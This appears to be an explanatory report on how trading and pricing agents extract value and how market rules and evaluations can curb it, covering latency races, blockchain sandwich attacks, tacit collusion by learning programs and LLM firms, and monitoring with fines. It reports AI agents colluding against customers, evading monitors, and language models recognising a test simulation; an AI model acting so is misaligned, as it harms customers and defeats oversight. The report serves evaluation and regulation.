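Ordinary market data can't show how common these races are, because they record only the orders that changed the order book and so omit traders who arrived too late. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed ones, obtained through a legal request. In these messages, a race appears as one success and at least one failure within a tiny fraction of a second.

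The average share in the FTSE 100 index of large British companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later, but the exchange processed it first because of small random delays in its computers. Races made up about 22 percent of the trading volume, but this depends on how a race is defined. The share rises to 44 percent if the messages can be up to 3 milliseconds apart.

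An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races when measured one second later. In total, though, race profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid just over 3 basis points for immediate trading, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by 17 percent. They also estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, but this figure is much less certain because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to every other market.

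These sums are what the racers win, but exchange messages don't record what the firms spend on winning. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. With six equal contestants, the simple contest formula would put the wasted spending at five sixths of the prize, but only the firms' accounts could confirm this.

The data are also from 2015, before language models traded. According to the catalogue entry for Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's replication data, the study's code is public, so an authority that can demand an exchange's messages could repeat the count today.

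### Extraction on a public ledger

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can study races without a legal request. A blockchain is a public record to which computers add transactions in batches, called blocks. Pending transactions are often public, and whoever assembles the block chooses their order. Unlike in a batch auction, transactions in the same block execute one after another at different prices, so traders compete, and often pay, for a good position.

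Many blockchain trades go through a *pool*, a program that holds two assets and sets prices by formula. In the common version, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, which makes the price $100, the same as on other exchanges. Leaving out fees, a customer who pays in $5,000 receives

1,000 − (1,000 × 100,000) / 105,000 = 47.6 tokens.

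The purchase pushes the pool's price up to about $110. An arbitrageur can now buy 47.6 tokens elsewhere for $4,762 and sell them to the pool for $5,000, earning $238. This brings the pool's price back to $100, so the next buyer doesn't overpay. The correction is useful, but if ten agents were ready to make it, an agent adds no value by being first.

A *sandwich trade* exploits the customer instead. The attacker sees the pending purchase, buys $5,000 of tokens just before it, and sells them just after. The customer pays a higher price because of the attacker's purchase, and the customer's own order raises the price further.

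| | Without the sandwich | With the sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the customer receives | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| Average price the customer pays | $105.00 | $115.50 |
| Attacker's profit | none | $475 |
| Profit from correcting the price afterwards | $238 | $196 |

The customer loses tokens worth $433 at the outside price, and the later arbitrageur loses the other $42. The attacker bears almost no risk, supplies nothing and leaves the price no more accurate than the arbitrageur would have left it. Customers can limit their losses by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept, but attackers can see that minimum and take everything above it.

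To find sandwich attacks, an evaluator can search each block for an account that buys a token just before a customer's purchase and sells it just after. Because the pool's formula is public, the evaluator can recalculate the block without the attacker's two trades and see what the customer would have received. Few other markets offer such an exact baseline. The record still has gaps because traders can send orders to block builders privately, one firm can use many accounts, and the ledger doesn't show what losing agents spent on computers.

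### Learning agents that hold back

Trading agents can also extract value without racing. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a few traders who know an asset's true value. As these traders buy more, the price rises towards that value and they earn less on each share.

A simplified example shows why informed traders would want to hold back. Suppose a share is worth $10 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. Two competing traders would each buy 3,333 shares and make $11,111. If they agreed to buy only 2,500 each, they would each make $12,500. The price would then rise by $5 instead of $6.67, so it would reflect half of the news instead of two thirds. Collusion among informed traders therefore makes prices less informative. But each trader has a reason to cheat, since it would make $14,063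 by buying 3,750 shares while the other bought 2,500.

The simulated traders were Q-learning programs like those in the pricing experiments. They couldn't communicate, but could observe the asset's value and the previous period's price. The market also contained *noise traders*, whose orders don't depend on the asset's value, and *information-insensitive investors*, who buy when the price is low and sell when it is high without following the news. A dealer set the price based on total orders. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, in two ways.

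In markets with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned a *price-trigger strategy*. If the last price moved only moderately on the news, they all traded cautiously. If it moved a lot, suggesting that someone had traded aggressively, they all did the same for a while, which reduced everyone's profits. The programs first learned to trade aggressively because this was profitable while their rivals were still choosing at random. Once they all did so, profits fell, and through occasional experiments they learned that caution was more profitable after a moderate price move.

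When noise made the price hard to interpret, the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose an aggressive trade makes $40 or loses $20 with equal probability, for an average gain of $10, while a cautious one always makes $6. A program that has a few early losses will estimate the aggressive trade's average at less than $6 and stop using it, so its estimate is never corrected. A program with early gains keeps using the trade, but a later run of losses can still make it stop. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers.

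An evaluator can tell the two mechanisms apart by changing the market, according to an earlier draft by Dou and colleagues:

| | Price triggers | Learning error |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More patient programs | More collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly loses | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |

Goldstein (2026) adds in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the programs did not collude at intermediate levels of noise. An evaluator who tested only one level could have missed the collusion.

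Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for conduct that involves no agreement, communication or intent. The word matters in court but does not change how much other investors lose. A more serious question is whether real trading firms would behave like this. All the simulated programs used the same algorithm with the same settings, and a better algorithm could break up the collusion that rests on a learning error. Dou and colleagues reply that no firm would upgrade, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would disappear. The London races suggest otherwise, since firms there kept buying faster equipment even though their rivals did the same.

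Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because AI agents don't know whether they are in an experiment. That is true of a Q-learning program, but not of the language models that recognised the vending simulation. It also doesn't make the simulated market realistic. Nobody has data on which traders use which algorithms, so there is no field study to compare with the simulation. The earlier draft describes the work more modestly, as a proof of concept.

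In an experiment described in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), algorithms acted as dealers and settled on uncompetitive prices. Thierry Foucault, one of the researchers, said the algorithms' behavior was easy to describe but very hard to predict or explain.

### Exploiting investors who follow trends

The programs above only react to what has happened. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) describes a follow-up by the same researchers, in which the programs also plan by estimating how today's trade will affect later prices. These programs target *positive-feedback investors*, who buy because the price has gone up and sell because it has gone down.

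Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $110 (the numbers are invented). Informed traders buy at an average of $105 and keep buying after the price passes $110. The rise attracts trend followers, who push the price to $120. The informed traders sell to them at an average of $118, and the price falls back to $110. The informed traders make $13 a share. They would have made $5 of this by trading on the news alone, and the other $8 comes from trend followers who overpaid. The same scheme works in reverse after bad news.

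Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why this is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far above the true value, each informed trader wants to sell before the others do. If one departs from the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little means of punishing that trader. The planning programs still learned to coordinate without communicating, using a more complicated set of price triggers. According to Goldstein, programs that only react did not produce the same pattern.

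The scheme depends on strong trend following, so an evaluator should start with no trend followers and add them gradually. The effect can also change direction. An abstract by the same researchers in the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) reports that AI traders sometimes cooperate to correct wrong prices and sometimes ride bubbles, depending on the market.

A language model that a firm deploys to trade may lose money to other traders' extractive strategies. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that language-model traders expect recent price changes to continue, as trend followers do. The evaluator should therefore test such an agent against a scripted trader that inflates the price and then sells, and record how much the agent loses.

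### What to record

A tester should collect four kinds of measures.

| Measure | In a simulation | In a real market |
|---|---|---|
| Profit by source | Compare each trade with the true value | Compare each trade with the price a second, a minute and a day later |
| Price informativeness | Average gap between price and true value | How well prices predict later company earnings |
| Other traders' costs | What they pay above the true value, or receive below it | Twice the gap between the price they get and the midpoint of the best bid and offer |
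| Spending on speed | Let agents buy faster access and add up the payments | Cost of links, hardware, data feeds and staff, including the losers' |

Evaluators need to sort a trading agent's profit into at least four categories: filling other people's orders at a quoted price, winning races to trade first, trading on original research, and selling to traders attracted by the agent's own buying. They can identify races from other traders' failed messages to the exchange. They can recognize the last category when the agent builds a position while the price moves away from the asset's true value, then closes it before the price returns.

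A test of how informative prices are needs to cover more than one time horizon. An agent that trades on an announcement within a microsecond makes the price accurate sooner, but Foucault argues that it can also reduce the reward for slower, more careful research. He and two colleagues found that American stock analysts had become better at forecasting earnings over the next year and worse at forecasting them several years ahead. They link the change to new kinds of data that mostly help with short-term forecasts. A tester who measured only how quickly prices react would miss any such decline, though the study doesn't show that fast trading caused this one.

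### Fast traders also supply liquidity

Defenders of fast trading say it makes markets more efficient and more *liquid*, meaning that investors can trade quickly and cheaply. They have a good case for electronic markets as a whole. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move away from human trading floors clearly reduced trading costs, though most of the improvement seems to have come by the mid-2000s, early in the change.

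The same firms also both take standing offers and make them. In the London races, the six most active firms accounted for about 80 percent of the sniping and other taking of standing offers, and they had made about 42 percent of the offers that traders took, so on balance they took offers made by everyone else. In the theory of Budish and colleagues, offers would be cheaper without sniping, because the firms making them would no longer have to charge for the risk of being too slow. This would be an answer to a firm that claimed its race profits pay for the offers it makes at other times.

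An evaluator can test this by running the market three times: with the agent, without it, and with the agent allowed to make offers but not to race. Suppose other investors' costs are 3.0 basis points in the first run, 3.4 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The agent's presence then saves them 0.4 basis points overall, though its racing costs them 0.5. If the agent instead stops making offers in the third run because they are unprofitable without racing, costs in that run will rise towards 3.4, and its defenders are right about that market.

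## Changing market rules and testing the effect

The aim of changing market rules is to make the most profitable strategy the one that adds the most surplus. Economists call this *mechanism design*. Unlike correcting one agent at a time, changing the rules also affects agents that nobody has tested. A small change is to let a trading agent make offers but not race, and a larger one is to switch to frequent batch auctions.

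### Charging for harm

One way to reach that aim is to charge each agent for the losses it causes everyone else. Its profit then equals its own gain minus those losses, so it can earn more only by raising total surplus.

Suppose a platform has one express delivery slot, and three agents value it at 100, 80 and 50. If the first agent wins, the second misses a gain of 80, so the rule charges the winner 80. The winner keeps 20, which is the extra value created by giving the slot to the first agent instead of the second. If the second agent bids 110 to win, it pays 100 for something worth 80, so it loses 20 and the total value created also falls by 20.

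This is the Vickrey auction described earlier. The payment goes to the platform, so it is a transfer. If the agents raced for the slot instead, they would spend much of that money on getting faster.

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism extends the charge to several goods. Suppose the platform sells two hours of computing time. Agent X values the two hours together at 100 and a single hour at nothing. Agents Y and Z each want one hour, which Y values at 70 and Z at 60. The best allocation gives Y and Z an hour each, for a total value of 130. Without Y, the best allocation would give X both hours, worth 100. With Y, the other agents get only Z's 60, so Y pays 100 − 60 = 40. By the same reasoning, Z pays 100 − 70 = 30. No agent acting alone can gain by misstating its values.

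Agents acting together can profit by overbidding. Suppose Y and Z really value an hour at 30 and 20, so X should win. If Y and Z both bid 100, they win, and each pays nothing because, according to the bids, neither reduces what the others get. Total surplus falls from 100 to 50.

A single agent can do the same with false identities. If it values the two hours at 50, it can register as two bidders, bid 100 for each hour and take both for free. Software can easily open a second account, so a market that uses VCG needs a reliable way to check who is bidding.

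Budgets cause two further problems. If the agent that values the delivery slot at 100 has only 60 to spend, the slot goes to the agent that values it at 80, and 20 of surplus is lost. The market operator may also run out of money. When a buyer values a good at 100 and it costs the seller 60, under VCG the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100, so the operator has to supply the other 40. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that nobody pays such a subsidy.

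These rules also depend on agents recognising that honesty is in their interest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in simulated markets that match workers to jobs or children to schools. Central matching rules generally produced more efficient and stable matches than free negotiation, and the agents reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But agents were not always more honest under a rule that made lying useless than under one where lying could sometimes benefit them. Designers therefore need to test how honest agents are under a rule, even when honesty is in theory the best strategy.

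### Prohibitions and fines

In an auction, the bids show how much harm the winner does to the losers. Nobody bids on behalf of a cartel's customers, so an authority has to detect the harm and set a penalty.

*Institutional AI* compares a written prohibition with enforced sanctions in the market where Lin and colleagues had found two firms dividing two products between them. Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) played against copies of themselves and against each other. Each of the six pairings completed 15 runs without rules, 15 with a fixed prohibition on collusion in the prompt, and 15 with a monitoring program and enforced sanctions.

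The program looked for firms that specialised in one product, dominated a product, changed their quantities in step or kept them too similar. It first warned firms, then fined them 35, 75 and finally 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum fine of $200. It could also suspend them. Firms that stopped dividing the market earned credits that reduced their fines. Each firm received a notice of its status every round.

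| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings. The prohibition reduced the score for pairs of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

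The paper explains the difference with a simple condition. Sanctions deter collusion if

probability of a sanction × size of the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding.

In the market-division example discussed earlier, each firm earned about 1,800 a round, roughly 350 more than under competition. A fine of 35 percent of those earnings is 630, which deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56 percent of the time. If the fine is 75 percent, a 26 percent chance of paying it is enough to deter the firm. If a prohibition carries no penalty, the expected fine is zero.

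The experiment doesn't show how much customers gained, because *Institutional AI* doesn't report consumer surplus and fines may account for some of the fall in profit. The paper does report a "profit excess", but the figures match the profit from a whole run divided by the competitive profit for a single round, so they can't show whether the firms earned more than they would have under competition.

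The collusion score measures specialisation and concentration, but firms can harm customers without either. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, the price is 70, the monopoly price, yet the score is zero. Customers lose about 444 per product per round compared with competition, more than the 368 they lost when the firms divided the market. The monitoring program might detect that the firms' quantities were too similar, but the score used to judge the program would not reflect this.

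The effect of the fines is also mixed with that of the notices, which gave sanctioned firms new feedback and advice every round, while the written prohibition never changed. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The hotel-market audit found a similar flaw.

The program also imposed sanctions rather than relying only on the threat of them. Over 90 runs, it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. Suspending one of two firms gives the other a temporary monopoly, so suspensions could hurt the customers they are meant to protect.

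### A charge that grows with the overcharge

A fine based on total profit is only loosely related to harm. In the standard pricing market, Garra tested a charge tied more closely to harm, drawing on Joseph Harrington's theory of cartels. In that theory, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

After each period, the simulation reduced a seller's profit by

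chance of detection × accumulated overcharge.

The chance of detection rose as the average price moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. The agents didn't know about the charge and saw only their reduced profits. Garra compared the charge with a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, and with a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive price. Each condition had seven runs with DeepSeek-V3.1.

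| Change to the market | Average price, profitability prompt | Runs above the competitive price | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 |
| Harm-based charge | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 |

The competitive price is $1.47 in the first three rows and about $1.38 with the third seller.

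With the profitability prompt, the charge removed most of the overpricing. If both sellers had set the average price throughout, customers would have gained about $20 a period and the sellers would have lost about $15 before paying the charge, so total surplus would have risen by about $5. The charge took less than 5 percent of the sellers' profit on average.

Seven runs of one model can't establish how large these effects are. The test is also easier than reality because the charge was secret. A real charge would be public, so firms could look for ways around it and argue in court about what the competitive price was, whereas Garra's program already had that price.

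Adding a third seller lowered prices the most, but it is not a light form of regulation, since someone has to supply real goods. Garra also notes that the third seller both disrupts coordination between the two original sellers and adds ordinary competition, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

### Steering customers towards cheaper sellers

A platform can make price cuts more rewarding without fining anyone. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that make sellers more visible to customers when they cut their prices. In a 2020 version, Johnson and colleagues call the simpler rule *price-directed prominence*.

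For example, suppose both sellers in the standard pricing market charge the monopoly price of $1.92, and the platform shows each customer only the cheaper one, choosing at random when prices are equal. Each seller earns about $26.6 a period. If one seller cuts its price by one cent, the platform shows it to every customer and it earns about $53.6, a gain of $27. When customers see both sellers, the most profitable price cut gains $7.4.

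If this temptation drove the price down to cost, customers would gain about $67 a period compared with a cartel of both sellers with both products shown to customers. The sellers would lose about the same amount. Total surplus would hardly change, because hiding a product that some customers prefer would offset the benefit of lower prices. A platform that cares mainly about customers might still choose the rule.

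Sellers could respond by taking turns at being the cheapest. Customers would then pay the cartel price and have less choice, which would reduce their surplus from about $33 to $22. Johnson and colleagues' theory shows that steering can greatly benefit customers even when patient sellers are trying to collude. In their simulations with Q-learning programs, however, those gains sometimes required a more complicated rule that considered past behaviour and did not treat all sellers alike. The rule made it harder for the programs to take turns and share the profits.

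A British regulation stopped Amazon's recommendation algorithm from favouring Amazon's own business. MSI's research summary *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?* reports that the rule increased price competition, mostly in niche markets with lower-rated products, but reduced variety, the number of purchases and average product ratings. An evaluator who recorded only prices would have missed these reductions.

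### How a new agent can distort the choice of rules

Rules can also backfire when the person who sets them reacts to new technology. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a case where that person changes the market rules in response to a new AI model that nobody ends up using.

In the example, Alice and Bob each have an agent, and the agents bargain over a sum that shrinks with every round of delay. A regulator first chooses the rules, including whether each side knows how patient the other is. Alice and Bob then each choose the model that serves them best, given the other's choice. The regulator wants the fairest outcome, with fairness scored from 0 to 1 by how close the agreed split is to equal.

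| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release, patience private | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After the release, same rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro (new) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| After the release, patience known | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

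Alice releases Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that score 0.990 for fairness, under which neither side wants the new model. Alice ends up 0.03 better off than before the release, and Bob ends up 0.04 worse off.

The table also shows that the regulator's response helped Bob, who would have received 0.40 under the old rules. Alice would have gained 0.02 from the new model even if the regulator had done nothing. The switch in rules added only 0.01, so most of her gain in this example didn't come from manipulating the regulator.

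Shapira and colleagues added one model at a time to every possible set drawn from 13 models, which gave more than 50,000 cases for each type of game and regulatory goal. In about a third of the cases where the addition helped one side and hurt the other, neither side used the new model. When the regulator kept the old rules after a model was added, its score fell in roughly 40 percent of cases, so leaving the rules unchanged isn't a safe choice.

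Letting the regulator ban models can make the problem worse. Being able to ban a few models gives the regulator many more combinations of rules and models to choose from, and a new model can shift its choice to a very different combination. The problem becomes rarer again when the regulator can ban enough models to exclude the new one and other troublesome options.

No firm is known to have released a model for this purpose. The study used results from older models to calculate what rational users and a well-informed regulator would do. Its 80,100 games cover so many pairings and market designs that each payoff is based on about 17 games on average, so a difference of 0.03 could be noise. The practical lesson doesn't depend on that figure. A regulator who looked only at the fairness score would see it drop from 1.000 to 0.990 and could miss that Bob had lost 8 percent of his payoff.

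### Bans, charges and side payments

Several larger proposals would change how agents deal with each other across a whole market. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue that a *mediator*, a third party that acts in the interest of everyone involved, should influence which agents people deploy. In one of their invented examples, two firms use AI agents to bargain over a contract, and Firm 2 can give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. When both firms use cheap models, the payoffs are:

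| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 uses the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Firm 2 doesn't use the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The tool earns Firm 2 an extra 0.05 but reduces Firm 1's earnings by 0.72. A mediator could ban it, which would raise the firms' combined earnings by 0.67 but also remove the tool from deals where it is useful. Charging 0.72 for each use would deter Firm 2 here and still let it use the tool when its gain exceeded the harm.

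The firms could also settle this themselves. Firm 1 could pay Firm 2 any amount between 0.05 and 0.72 to leave the tool out, and both would be better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people can deal with side effects this way if bargaining is easy enough. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to help by making it easier to learn what people want, enforce promises and verify identities, which could make some market designs practical for the first time.

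Even when bargaining is easy, some problems remain. A firm might buy a harmful tool just to get others to pay for it not to be used. If the tool harms thousands of people, each may hope the others will pay. And when each side hides how much it stands to gain or lose, they will fail to reach some worthwhile agreements, as in any other negotiation.

### Mediators and contracts in tests

Researchers have tested mediators and side payments with AI agents, but only in small games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games.

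In the experiment's Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. A contract that makes a defector pay the other player 2 is therefore a harm-based charge, and it makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. A mediator is a program to which players can delegate their decision. It cooperates for them if everyone has delegated, and defects for them otherwise. The agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them.

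The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to models with higher payoffs over 1,000 steps.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners who can see past behaviour | 0.23 to 0.32 | not measured |
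| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with side payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these rules except the weaker version of visible history can sustain full cooperation in the same strong sense, so the large differences in the middle column show why a rule needs testing. The averages also hide transfers. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have received under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.56.

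The results in the last column are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of adaptation, in which users abandoned models that earned little. No agent was trained to find loopholes in the contracts or to take over the mediator.

A bigger problem for markets is that the players in these games have no customers. Two sellers in a price war are also in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they "cooperate" by forming a cartel. A mediator that raised both sellers' prices would get a perfect score. The same concern applies to a theory that Hadfield and Koh discuss, in which agents that can read each other's code cooperate even when they meet only once. A mediator for a market has to act for the buyers too, and the evaluator has to count their surplus.

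### Separate economies, payment by results and certificates

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, go further and propose designing whole economies for AI agents. Agents would trade in a "sandbox" with limited links to the human economy, perhaps using their own currency, so that a crash among agents would be less likely to spread. A sandbox with no links would be useless, so designers would have to decide how much trade to allow across the boundary.

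Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The goal is an outcome where no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency. Equal budgets would keep rich users from outbidding poor ones just by spending more, but they concede that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly. People without agents would need some other way to take part. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

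It also suggests paying agents according to the value they contribute to a result. The same rule could apply to intermediaries, such as shopping assistants. In the suitcase example, the best suitcase left the user a surplus of 40 and the sponsor's left 10. An assistant paid a tenth of the user's surplus would earn 4 for recommending the best one and 1 for the sponsor's. But if the sponsor offered a commission of 12, the assistant would still favour the sponsor, so the rule works only if it also bans commissions or deducts them from the assistant's pay. Someone also has to measure the surplus, and users have a reason to understate it if that lowers their bill.

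*Certification* would require an agent to pass a test before making market decisions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors may first need testing in a sealed sandbox. Certification would suit tests for collusion, misleading sales claims and biased recommendations, provided that firms renew the certificate whenever they change the agent's model, prompt, tools or data.

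Certificates can also become a source of rents. If an authority issued only ten, firms would compete for them much as Krueger's importers competed for licences. Established firms would also have an interest in making the test expensive. An authority can reduce this risk by certifying every agent that passes, publishing the standard and checking whether the test keeps out safe competitors. Payment by results and certification both still need trials in markets with capable agents.

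### Running a trial

A trial of a new rule should give the agents enough time and incentive to work around it. The procedure below applies to fines, platform rankings, auctions and the pricing-algorithm laws described earlier.

1. **State the prediction.** Write down which conduct the rule should change, who should gain and what result would count as failure. Include conduct that the rule should leave alone, such as honest price cuts.
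2. **Measure the baseline.** Run the market under the old rules, following the earlier checklist for test markets.
3. **Change one thing.** Introduce the rule and keep everything else the same. If the rule comes with warnings or notices, add a condition that has only those.
4. **Let the agents adapt.** Tell them the rule and give their owners a reason to maximise profit under it. Allow new prompts, different models, messages between rivals and second accounts if a real market would. Pay a separate team to find loopholes, and test new models even if nobody currently wants to use them.
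5. **Count everything.** Add three items to the usual accounts: the fines, which are transfers, the cost of monitoring, and the money that firms spend on evasion.
6. **Take the rule away in some markets.** If the old conduct returns there and not elsewhere, the rule was probably responsible for the change.

In a live market, the evaluator should introduce the rule in randomly chosen regions or product categories. Applying it to randomly chosen sellers would give misleading results, because one seller's price affects its rivals. Firms that sell in several regions may also change their conduct in the regions without the rule, so the evaluator should check for this.

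The evaluator's verdict can depend on when they take the measurements. The invented figures below are for a rule that fines sellers for high prices. Sellers' surplus is what remains after they pay their fines.

| | Old rules | New rule, first month | New rule, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' surplus | 400 | 480 | 430 |
| Sellers' surplus | 300 | 230 | 250 |
| Fines collected | 0 | 20 | 10 |
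| Cost of monitoring and evasion | 0 | −15 | −40 |
| Total surplus | 700 | 715 | 650 |

After a month, the rule appears to have raised total surplus by 15. But once the sellers hire people to disguise their pricing and the authority hires more people to catch them, total surplus is 50 lower than under the old rules. Customers are still 30 better off, so some authorities might keep the rule, but they should first look for a cheaper way to give customers the same gain.
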